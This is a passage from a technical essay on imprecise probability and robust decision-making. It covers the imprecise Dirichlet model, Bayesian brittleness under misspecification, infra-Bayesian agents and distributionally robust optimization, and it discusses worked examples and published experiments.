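
The interval has width $s/(n+s)$, so $s$ controls the speed of learning. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, describes the two extremes. As $s$ approaches zero, a single red marble makes the reasoner certain that the next will be red. If the set admits every value of $s$, its mixtures can approximate any prior, and the reasoner is as unable to learn as the doctor who started from complete ignorance, because there is always some prior in the set whose prediction the data barely change.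 After a thousand red marbles, for example, a prior with $s = 1{,}000{,}000$ and an initial guess of zero still puts the probability of red at about 0.001. Near-ignorance permits learning because it sets an upper limit on $s$.

### Six successes in seven trials

Walley wrote in 1991 that conclusions from an imprecise model are "automatically robust", because they do not depend on arbitrary assumptions. Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, objected that the choice of the set of priors is itself arbitrary. In his example, six of seven trials have succeeded, and the reasoner must take one side of a bet on the next trial. Betting on success gains 1 if the trial succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so it is worthwhile if the probability of success exceeds 0.8. The two precise priors below are the best-known choices for an unknown success rate, and $s=1$ and $s=2$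 are the most popular settings of the imprecise model.

| Starting point | Probability of another success | Side chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.81 | success |
| Uniform prior | 0.78 | failure |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s=1$ | 0.75 to 0.875 | success, by Γ-maximin |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, $s=2$ | 0.67 to 0.89 | failure, by Γ-maximin |

With $s=1$, the worst expected result is −0.25 for betting on success and −0.375 for betting on failure, so Γ-maximin chooses success. With $s=2$, the worst results are −0.67 and −0.44, so it chooses failure. When the options are two sides of one bet, Γ-maximin always picks the side favoured by the midpoint of the interval. Here the midpoint is the probability from Jeffreys' prior when $s=1$ and from the uniform prior when $s=2$, so the imprecise reasoner bets as a precise reasoner with that prior would.

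Walley argued that the choice of $s$ matters less than the choice of a precise prior, because the interval for $s=2$ contains the one for $s=1$. This is a fair defence of statements about probability, since if the probability of success is at least 0.67 with $s=2$, that also holds for any smaller $s$. It helps less with decisions. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both sides of the bet for both values of $s$, but if the odds are 5 to 2, they require a bet on success when $s=1$ and permit either side when $s=2$, while both precise priors favour success. Cattaneo adds that a precise Bayesian can also decline to choose if abstaining has a stated value, so a fair comparison must offer that option to both kinds of reasoner.

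Imprecision does bring some stability before any data arrive. In *Robustness of Natural Extension*, Troffaes and Hable (2011) studied how errors in a reasoner's stated prices affect the prices derived from them by natural extension. The derived prices can be unstable when the stated prices barely avoid a sure loss. In one example, an arbitrarily small change to the stated prices cuts a derived upper prevision from 2 to 1. For finite sets of outcomes, they proved that the derived prices are stable exactly when all sufficiently small changes to the stated prices avoid sure loss. Mixing a little complete ignorance into the model always ensures this stability.

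Updating can undo that stability. Suppose a quantity equals 1, 2 or 3, its lower prevision is 1.99, and the reasoner learns that it isn't 2. One distribution in the set put 99% on 2 and 1% on 1, so the lower prevision falls to 1. If the lower prevision had started at 2.01, every distribution in the set would have put more weight on 3 than on 1, and the lower prevision would have stayed at 2.01.

The imprecise Dirichlet model has a similar problem when the reasoner sees the outcomes only indirectly. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, gave a condition under which near-ignorance then prevents learning, and argued that indirect observation is by far the most common case in practice. Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example with $s=1$ and nine trials, seven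 of them reported as successes. If the reports are always right, the lower probability of success on the tenth trial is 0.7. If each report has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the lower probability is 0, because the set contains priors that put almost all their weight on a success rate of zero. A single real success would rule out that rate, but a reported success could be an error, and under a sufficiently extreme prior seven errors are the more likely explanation.

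His repair is a cut-off of the kind that Augustin and Schollmeyer discuss, which discards the priors that made the data least probable. If it discards every prior that gave the data less than 1% of the highest probability any prior gave them, and the error rate is 1%, the lower probability is 0.704. Under this rule, even a reasoner whose set contains every prior can learn. But the rule is incoherent in Walley's sense, and its results can depend on the order in which the data arrive.

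### When the data contradict the prior

Suppose an expert puts a success rate between 0.6 and 0.8, and treats this judgement as worth ten observations. If seven of ten trials then succeed, the interval becomes 0.65 to 0.75. If none succeeds, it becomes 0.30 to 0.40, which is just as narrow even though the expert was badly wrong. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict.

In 2009, Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin built on an idea in Walley's 1991 book and proposed letting the strength of the prior vary as well. If the expert's judgement is worth anything from one to ten observations, seven successes in ten trials still give 0.65 to 0.75. But ten failures now give 0.05 to 0.40, which is wider than the interval before the trials. The low end comes from the weakest priors and the high end from the strongest. After a hundred failures, the interval is 0.01 to 0.07. This protects the reasoner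 against a bad prior, because the wider interval is a warning while data are scarce, and the reasoner still learns as more data arrive.

However, the warning depends only on the number of successes. Seven successes followed by three failures have the same effect as those results in any other order, even if the success rate is falling sharply, because every prior in the set is used with the same sampling model, which assumes a constant rate.

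### When every prior shares a wrong sampling model

Under regularity conditions, the posterior of a precise Bayesian with a wrong sampling model settles on the parameter value

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ E_{\text{true}}\bigl[\log f(x\mid\theta)\bigr].$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much worse a distribution predicts the data than the true one does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The member of a model closest to the truth by this measure can still be a bad guide to a particular question. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a normal model, which ends up with the right mean and standard deviation whatever the true distribution is. Under the normal model, the chance of a result six or more standard deviations from the mean is about 1 in 500 million, but for some distributions with the same mean and standard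 deviation it is 1 in 36. Data from such an extreme distribution would soon look non-normal, but a distribution with a normal-looking middle and somewhat heavier tails could go unnoticed for a long time.

Varying the prior does not help. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, so if every prior in the set assigns zero probability to everything outside the model, every posterior does too. Worse, the posteriors from all priors that give some weight to the neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ normally converge on it, so the interval narrows around the wrong answer.

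The doctor's test is an example of this. If 10% of patients are ill and the false-alarm rate is 8%, then 16.2% of tests come back positive. A doctor who assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% will conclude, after enough patients, that $(0.162-0.05)/(0.9-0.05)\approx13\%$ are ill. A doctor who uses a set of priors for the disease rate, but assumes the same 5% false-alarm rate with each, reaches the same figure. The test results alone cannot reveal the mistake, because the wrong model fits the share of positives perfectly.

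The posterior may even take a very long time to find the best available approximation. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) had a Bayesian predict a number from up to 50 or 100 other measurements, of which only four mattered. The models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but about half of the data points had no noise and were exactly zero in every measurement, while the rest were noisy. The right prediction rule was among the candidates, so the models were wrong only about the noise. Yet the posterior moved towards models with many irrelevant measurements, its predictions were bad, and its error estimates were too low. It eventually recovered, but later with 100 measurements than with 50, and the pattern suggests that with infinitely many it never would. The same method did very well when the noise assumption was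 correct.

The trouble comes from averaging. The complex models agree with one another at the zero points and disagree elsewhere, so a blend of them imitates the uneven noise, which no single model can do. The blend gives the data a higher probability than the best single model does, and Bayes' rule therefore favours it. Grünwald and van Ommen weaken the data's influence with an exponent $\eta$, called the learning rate:

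$$\text{posterior}\ \propto\ \text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and at 0 the reasoner learns nothing from the data. For each $\eta$, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and scores how well models drawn at random from the posterior so far predict the next point. It then keeps the $\eta$ with the best total score. Scoring the models one at a time removes the advantage of blending their predictions. SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Replacing the original prior over models with a uniform one made no visible difference, so a set containing just those two priors would have given a narrow range of wrong predictions. The paper describes its data as "evilly chosen", and how often real data behave like this is an open question.

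### Sets of sampling models

The alternative is to put sampling models in the set as well, as Augustin and others have done. The reasoner then applies Bayes' rule to every pair of prior and sampling model. Distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods from machine learning and operations research, also works with a set of data distributions. A doctor who allows any false-alarm rate from 2% to 10% will conclude, after unlimited testing, that between 8% and 16% of patients are ill. The interval contains the true 10%, but further tests of the same kind will never narrow it. To narrow it, the doctor would have to measure the false-alarm rate, say by testing people known to be healthy.

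This works because the doctor knows what could be wrong with the model. A reasoner who doesn't know might admit every sampling model within some small distance of the original. Owhadi and colleagues proved that this can be disastrous. They measured the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event (a weaker measure of distance gives the same result). Their first theorem concerns data recorded to within a precision $\delta$, and requires that

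$$\lim_{\delta\to0}\ \sup_{x,\theta}\ P_\theta\bigl(\text{data point within }\delta\text{ of }x\bigr)=0,$$

which holds for most models of continuous quantities. Then, for any permitted distance above zero and a fine enough $\delta$, the posterior value of any quantity of interest ranges at least from the lowest to the highest value that the original prior allowed. This is true whatever the data are and however many there are.

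Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and a single measurement of it gives one half. The original model has a parameter $\theta$ that shifts the distribution from near 0 to near 1, and the posterior estimate of the mean is one half. We then alter the model by cutting a tiny gap around one half out of every distribution with $\theta$ below 0.999. The altered model is almost identical to the original, but now practically only the distributions near 1 can produce the measurement, so the posterior estimate rises to nearly 1. Cutting the gap out of every distribution except those near 0 would instead lower the estimate to nearly 0.

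A second theorem covers reasoners who specify finitely many features of the unknown distribution, such as its first $k$ moments (the averages of $X$, $X^2$ and so on), and leave the rest open. In one case, the upper estimate of the mean is 1/2 before the data and at least

$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}$$

after a single measurement. With one moment specified, a precision of about $10^{-9}$ guarantees an upper estimate of 0.99. With five, the same guarantee needs a precision of about $10^{-34}$, far beyond any instrument. Specifying more features therefore seems to help at a realistic precision.

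### Must a robust reasoner give up learning?

One objection is that nobody would hold a model with a gap exactly where the measurement later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors in robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data. They describe the practice correctly. Berger and Sellke's bound for p-values, for example, comes from a prior that puts half its weight exactly on the observed effect. But the reply is weaker against robust Bayesians who require every prior in the set to be sensible on its own, since they can exclude models with such gaps, much as Berger and Berliner excluded priors with spikes.

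Another objection is that the altered models make the data extremely improbable. To test it, Owhadi and colleagues required every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor $\alpha$ of a reference value. The quantity of interest was the chance that a measurement exceeds 3/4, with an upper probability of 1/2 before any data. Afterwards, as the precision becomes ever finer, the upper probability is

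$$\frac{1}{1+1/\alpha^2}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ it stays at 1/2, but then the data are equally probable under every distribution and the reasoner learns nothing. It rises to 0.8 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.99 at $\alpha=10$. If the tolerance applies to each data point separately, more data make the problem worse: a tolerance of 10% per point gives 0.87 after ten points and more than 0.999 after fifty. They conclude that learning and robustness conflict. A reasoner learns because some distributions explain the data better than others, and a worst-case prior depends on those same differences.

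The statistician Christian Hennig suggested requiring smooth or single-peaked distributions, which would forbid the sudden gaps, in a comment on Owhadi and Scovel's blog post *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Owhadi and Scovel replied that there is another kind of fragility when the truth lies outside the model. Giving the truth a tiny weight in the prior barely changes the prior, but with enough data the posterior then converges to the truth instead of staying away from it. Hennig thought this unremarkable, since no sensible person gives zero probability to a serious possibility. Owhadi and Scovel agreed for a bounded set of parameters that contains the truth, but a reasoner with a misspecified model has excluded the truth without knowing it. A set that contains both priors offers some protection because its interval continues to include the truth, though it also continues to include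 the model's wrong answer, however much data arrive.

The theorem also means that two precise Bayesians with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, so none of this favours a single prior. The problem disappears when the number of possible outcomes is finite and small enough. Owhadi and Scovel therefore recommend coarser models, although these lose some ability to converge on the truth.

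### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the whole world, partly because the world contains the agent. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over a set, as in Γ-maximin. Each member of the set is a probability distribution with a scale factor and an added constant, and the constant makes the update differ from Walley's generalized Bayes rule. When an observation rules out some course of events, Walley's rule drops it and rescales what remains. An infra-Bayesian agent adds the reward it would have expected from that course of events to the constant.

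In the dilation example, a reasoner who combines Walley's rule with Γ-maximin plans to buy the ticket but refuses once the friend reports a match. The infra-Bayesian agent still counts the part of the plan's value that came from a possible mismatch, which is $0.3-0.5p$ if the second coin lands heads with probability $p$. Buying now adds $0.5p-0.2$, for a total of 0.1 whatever $p$ is. Refusing adds nothing and leaves a worst case of −0.2, so the agent buys, as planned. Its choice depends on payoffs from a mismatch that it knows did not happen, and Walley's conditional prices ignore those payoffs.

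In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind. In their main learning experiment, it repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but none over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both, and those in the table always took the arm that currently looked best. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

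| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's because it was too cautious.

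The experiment is very small, with two arms, a handful of hypotheses and no changing state of the world. The Bayesian also fails only with quite an extreme prior. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of the loss at each pull of the trapped arm, so the better arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian who knew which arm was better would avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world exceeded 4%. More importantly, even the badly wrong prior gave the risky world some probability, and the infra-Bayesian agent's set included it too. The experiment therefore tests protection against a bad prior, not against a world outside the agent's hypotheses, which is the problem Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism to solve.

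## Is distributionally robust optimization the same theory?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of data distributions, which the field calls an ambiguity set. If $\ell(x,\xi)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the outcome is $\xi$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the ambiguity set, DRO solves

$$\min_x\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}}\ E_Q[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

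When $\mathcal{A}$ is a credal set, the inner part is the upper prevision of the loss. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to apply results from one field to the other. The DRO decision is then the Γ-maximin choice, with losses in place of rewards. The set doesn't have to be convex. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so adding all mixtures of the set's members doesn't change the worst case.

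In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. His problem fits Walley's theory closely. Knowing the mean and variance amounts to having a fair price for the demand and another for its square, and the worst-case expected loss is the upper price that natural extension derives from those two prices. The same formula appears in economics as maxmin expected utility and in financial mathematics as coherent risk measures. Since the mathematics is shared, any disagreement must come from which sets of distributions people use and what they do with them.

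### Three sets around one distribution

Suppose a decision leads to a loss of 0, 1 or 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the expected loss is 1.4. Three common ambiguity sets allow for an error of size $\varepsilon=0.1$ in those probabilities.

The trimming set contains every distribution formed by deleting up to a tenth of the probability and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Deleting the full tenth from the outcome with loss 0 raises the expected loss most. This leaves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 before rescaling, and the expected loss becomes $(0.4+1)/0.9\approx1.56$. This is the average loss over the worst 90% of outcomes, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

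The contamination set has the same form as Berger's ε-contamination class, but it contains data distributions instead of priors. A tenth of the probability can go anywhere, and the expected loss is highest when that tenth goes to the outcome with a loss of 10, which gives $0.9\times1.4+0.1\times10=2.26$.

The total-variation set contains every distribution that changes the probability of any event by at most 0.1, so 0.1 of probability can move from the loss of 0 to the loss of 10. The probabilities then become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the expected loss is 2.4.

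| Set | Worst-case expected loss | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution only | mean | 1.4 |
| Trimming | mean of the worst $1-\varepsilon$ of outcomes | 1.56 |
| Contamination | $(1-\varepsilon)\times$ mean $+\ \varepsilon\times$ largest loss | 2.26 |
| Total variation | $(1-\varepsilon)\times$ trimmed value $+\ \varepsilon\times$ largest loss | 2.4 |

Trimming can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability under the original distribution. If the loss of 10 had started with probability zero, it would have stayed at zero after any amount of trimming.

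### Losses without an upper limit

The last two formulas require a largest loss, and many problems don't have one. For example, a newsvendor who loses 8 for every unit of unmet demand has no largest loss if demand is unbounded. Even with $\varepsilon=0.001$, the contamination set contains distributions that put probability 0.001 on arbitrarily large demand. The worst-case expected loss is therefore infinite for every order size, so DRO can't be used to rank them.

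Chen and colleagues avoid this by confining the contamination to a bounded region that holds most of the data. They use one part of the data to fix the region's shape, for example an ellipsoid around the mean, and the other $m$ held-out points to fix its size. They pick the smallest region whose share of the held-out points, minus a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, is at least $1-\gamma$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the region then has a true probability of at least $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma=\delta=0.05$ this takes at least 738 held-out points, so the method doesn't suit small samples. The worst case is now finite because the formula takes the largest loss over the region.

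The paper's guarantee covers outcomes outside this set by adding a term that relies on the assumption that extreme losses are not too heavy-tailed in the environment where the decision will apply. The training data can't show how large that term is. The method therefore replaces an infinite worst case with an assumption about extremes. That assumption is reasonable for house prices, but a reasoner who knows nothing about the extremes could not supply it.

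The method did well in the experiments. The first was a newsvendor problem with five products, heavy-tailed demand, and sudden spikes in 0%, 10% or 20% of the test cases. With spikes, the method gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of costs than three DRO methods based on Kullback–Leibler divergence and one designed to resist outliers. Without spikes, it was too cautious at large values of $\varepsilon$, but roughly matched the others at its best setting. It took 1.3 seconds per run, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 for the divergence methods and 23.5 for the outlier-resistant one.

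The second experiment fitted a linear model to house prices in the eastern half of California and tested it on the westernmost fifth. The method's average error was about \$107,000, compared with \$123,000 for the best rival, another DRO method, and \$127,000 for an ordinary fit. Over the worst 2% of predictions, the average errors were \$239,000, \$265,000 and \$277,000, respectively.

The third concerned a classifier for online comments, scored on 16 groups defined by a comment's label and the identities the comment mentions. GroupDRO, an existing method, minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of the groups. Chen and colleagues added contamination to this set of mixtures.

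| Training method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| GroupDRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| GroupDRO with contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Restricting GroupDRO to the bounded region without the contamination changed almost nothing (45.3% accuracy on the worst group), so the contamination seems to account for the improvement. Still, 51.6% is about chance level for a yes-or-no question. The classifier was a simple linear one, chosen to compare training methods rather than to maximize accuracy.

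### What the two theories use the set for

In Walley's theory the set expresses what the reasoner believes, and its size reflects how little evidence there is. In DRO the set is usually a safety margin. Most modern versions centre it on the observed data and give it a radius. Some users choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with high probability, and others choose the radius that performs best on validation data. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the problem becomes ordinary optimization under the true distribution. Chen and colleagues interpret $\varepsilon$ as the probability that the source of information is unreliable, which is a belief, but they tune it by validation in the housing and comment experiments, so the value they use need not match that belief.

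A set can also come from a list of concrete possibilities. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) combines every plausible environment, such as a hospital's patient population, with every plausible labeller, such as a doctor who annotates scans. Three hospitals and four doctors give twelve distributions, and the credal set contains all their mixtures. The worst case is always one of the twelve, and there is no radius to tune. With only one hospital, the greatest total-variation distance within the set equals the highest rate of disagreement between any two doctors, which is easy to measure. This is closer to Walley's intention, because each member stands for something that could be true. But the set doesn't protect against possibilities missing from the list.

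The theories also differ when the distributions in the set disagree about which option is better. In the contamination example, the expected loss runs from 1.26 to 2.26. Suppose the alternative is a certain loss of 2. DRO picks the certain loss because 2 is less than the worst-case expected loss of 2.26. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both options, because each is better under some distributions in the set. DRO can't suspend judgement like this, although its users can also compute the lower bound of 1.26.

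The biggest difference may be in learning. Walley's reasoner applies Bayes' rule to every member of the set, whereas DRO usually estimates one distribution from the data and draws a set around it. DRO therefore avoids the brittleness that Owhadi and colleagues proved, where updating every model in a tiny neighbourhood can produce almost any conclusion. When the set is drawn after the data, a total-variation radius of 0.1 can raise the expected loss by at most a tenth of the gap between the largest and smallest losses, which is the rise from 1.4 to 2.4 in the example. However, the sets drawn before and after new data need not fit together in the way that Walley's coherence requires.

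Finally, a DRO set covers data distributions, while Berger's classes usually cover priors, so DRO can address a wrong sampling model directly.

### A neighbourhood around the posterior

Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, brought the DRO approach into Bayesian statistics. They start from an ordinary posterior $\pi_0$ for the quantities that affect the loss, and consider every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence $C$ of it. The least favourable one has a simple form:

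$$\pi^*(\theta)\ \propto\ \pi_0(\theta)\,e^{\lambda L(\theta)},$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the loss and $\lambda$ grows with $C$. If the three-loss distribution is the posterior, $\lambda=0.1$ changes its probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.22. The expected loss rises from 1.4 to 2.6, and the divergence is about 0.067. Few people have any intuition for whether 0.067 is a lot, and Watson and Holmes call the choice of $C$ an open problem.

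One way to handle that is to try many values of $C$ and see when the best decision changes. Holmes later illustrated the reasoning with a forecast of rain. If someone uses a probability of 0.4 but thinks anything from 0.3 to 0.5 is reasonable, the imprecision matters only if the best action changes within that range.

Watson and Holmes tried this on a fictitious vaccine-funding decision with a 28-parameter model. Under the posterior, the existing policy had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its losses varied more. A very small $C$ was enough to make vaccination the better choice. When they replaced the worst case with random changes to the posterior, the existing policy was still more likely to be the better choice, even when the changes were large. So whether the decision counts as robust depends on whether one guards against worst-case or random errors. In a second example,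 on breast cancer screening, the best schedule started at age 59 with a scan every 15 months, and a small $C$ was again enough to make starting at 55 better.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, objected that the method can give a false impression of robustness. With a lot of data the posterior is very narrow, and so is a neighbourhood of fixed $C$ around it, even if the model is badly wrong. For example, the doctor from the previous section assumes a wrong false-alarm rate and so estimates that 13% of patients are ill when 10% are. After 10,000 patients, the doctor's posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points. Within a divergence $C$, the mean of a normal posterior can move by at most $\sqrt{2C}$ standard deviations. With $C=0.067$ that is 0.16 points, far too little to correct an error of about 3 points.

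They were also puzzled that each action has its own least favourable distribution, which seems to make beliefs depend on what one does. I think this matters less than the first objection. If the whole set represents the belief, its worst member for an action is used only to score that action, as has always been the case in Γ-maximin.

### A better centre for the set

When a wrong model distorts the posterior, one remedy is to centre the ambiguity set on a more robust distribution. In *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) reweight the observed data at random many times, find the member of the model closest to each reweighted sample, and centre the set on the average of the resulting distributions. They measure distance by maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function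 from a family of smooth functions. A few outliers affect this measure much less than they affect Kullback–Leibler divergence.

With high probability, the true distribution lies within

$$\text{(distance from the truth to the nearest model)}\ +\ \text{(a term that shrinks like }1/\sqrt n)$$

of the centre. A radius of that size therefore guarantees that the worst-case loss is at least the true expected loss. The catch is the first term, since a reasoner who knew how far the model was from the truth would already know a good deal about what was wrong with it.

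The main test was again a newsvendor problem, with 20 observations and 100 repetitions. It compared the new method with three Bayesian DRO methods that use an ordinary posterior and Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with one method that uses no model and builds the set around the raw data. When demand had two peaks and the model allowed only one, the ordinary Bayesian methods needed very large sets and made costly decisions. The new method and the model-free method both did much better, and the model-free method had slightly lower average costs. The new method had the best trade-off between the mean and variance of costs when outliers made up 10% or 20% of the training data and none of the test data. With no outliers, two of the ordinary Bayesian methods did better.

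A portfolio problem with five assets gave similar results. Outliers worsened the results of all the competing methods but did not affect the new one, although the method without a model matched it at larger radii when 10% of the data were outliers. The new method takes more computation. It seems worth using when someone needs a model and has reason to distrust some of the data.

### Credal sets made by DRO

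DRO can also produce a credal set. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train up to 20 neural networks on the same images. One learns from every example in each batch, another only from the half with the highest losses, and the rest fall in between. In the terms used above, each network minimises the worst case over a trimming set, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 0.5. For a new image, the lowest and highest probabilities the networks give each class define a credal set, and a wide set indicates uncertainty.

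Wang and colleagues tested whether that uncertainty could distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which came from the dataset CIFAR-10. Each score below is the chance that a random unfamiliar image, here from CIFAR-100, receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one.

| How uncertainty is measured | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble trained by DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement around the average prediction | 90.6% | 91.6% |
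| Credal set | 91.6% | 92.5% |

DRO training and the credal set each add about one percentage point. On tissue scans from hospitals whose scanners differed from those in the training data, the method was also the best of three at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong.

The reason it works is less clear. The proposed explanation is that the networks disagree because they are trained for different degrees of change between training and use. Yet with five networks, the CIFAR-100 score was 91.4% whether the most extreme network learned from the hardest 50% of examples or the hardest 90%. The advantage may also depend on the setup. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, ran the method in a different setup, and it scored 91.8%, the same as a credal set from an ordinary ensemble.

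### Two uncertainties, two parameters

Löhr and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that the two kinds of set answer different questions. A DRO set reweights the outcomes of one estimated distribution, to guard against bad luck. A credal set ranges over the models that the evidence leaves plausible, to guard against a wrong estimate. They call the two "orthogonal" and give each its own parameter. The tail level $\tau$ says what share of the worst outcomes matters. The plausibility level $\alpha$ keeps every model whose likelihood is at least $\alpha$ times that of the best one. Their rule picks the prediction $p$ that solves

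$$\min_p\ \sup_{q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\ E_q\bigl[\max(\ell(p,Y)-v,\,0)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ is the credal set and $v$ is a threshold, set from $\tau$, below which losses don't count. With $\alpha=1$ only the best model remains, and the rule minimises CVaR under it. With $\tau=1$ every loss counts, and the rule is ordinary Γ-maximin.

A simulated driving task shows why one parameter may not be enough. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. A long detour is safe, but worse on average. Each agent plans from a fixed record that contains only $k$ observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximises expected reward always takes the short route. An agent that minimises CVaR under the best estimate also takes it as long as the record contains no crash, because its estimated crash probability is then zero. Focusing on the worst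 5% of outcomes can multiply a probability by 20, but this leaves a zero probability unchanged. The agent with a credal set never crashed. After five safe crossings of a cell, every crash probability up to 0.37 is still at least a tenth as likely as the best estimate, so an agent with $\alpha=0.1$ still takes these probabilities into account.

The experiment supports the distinction for DRO sets that only reweight observed outcomes, such as trimming sets and Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods. But a contamination set can put probability on a crash nobody has seen. Even so, a fixed $\varepsilon$ would be the same after five safe crossings as after five thousand, while the credal set narrows as evidence grows, so there is still a case for a separate parameter.

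Second, none of the three agents was a Bayesian with a single prior. With a uniform prior, the estimated crash probability after five safe crossings is $1/7$ per cell, or about 37% for the whole route. An agent that minimised CVaR with that estimate would also recognise the danger. The task therefore shows that an agent needs to represent its uncertainty about the model, but not that it needs a set of distributions to do so.
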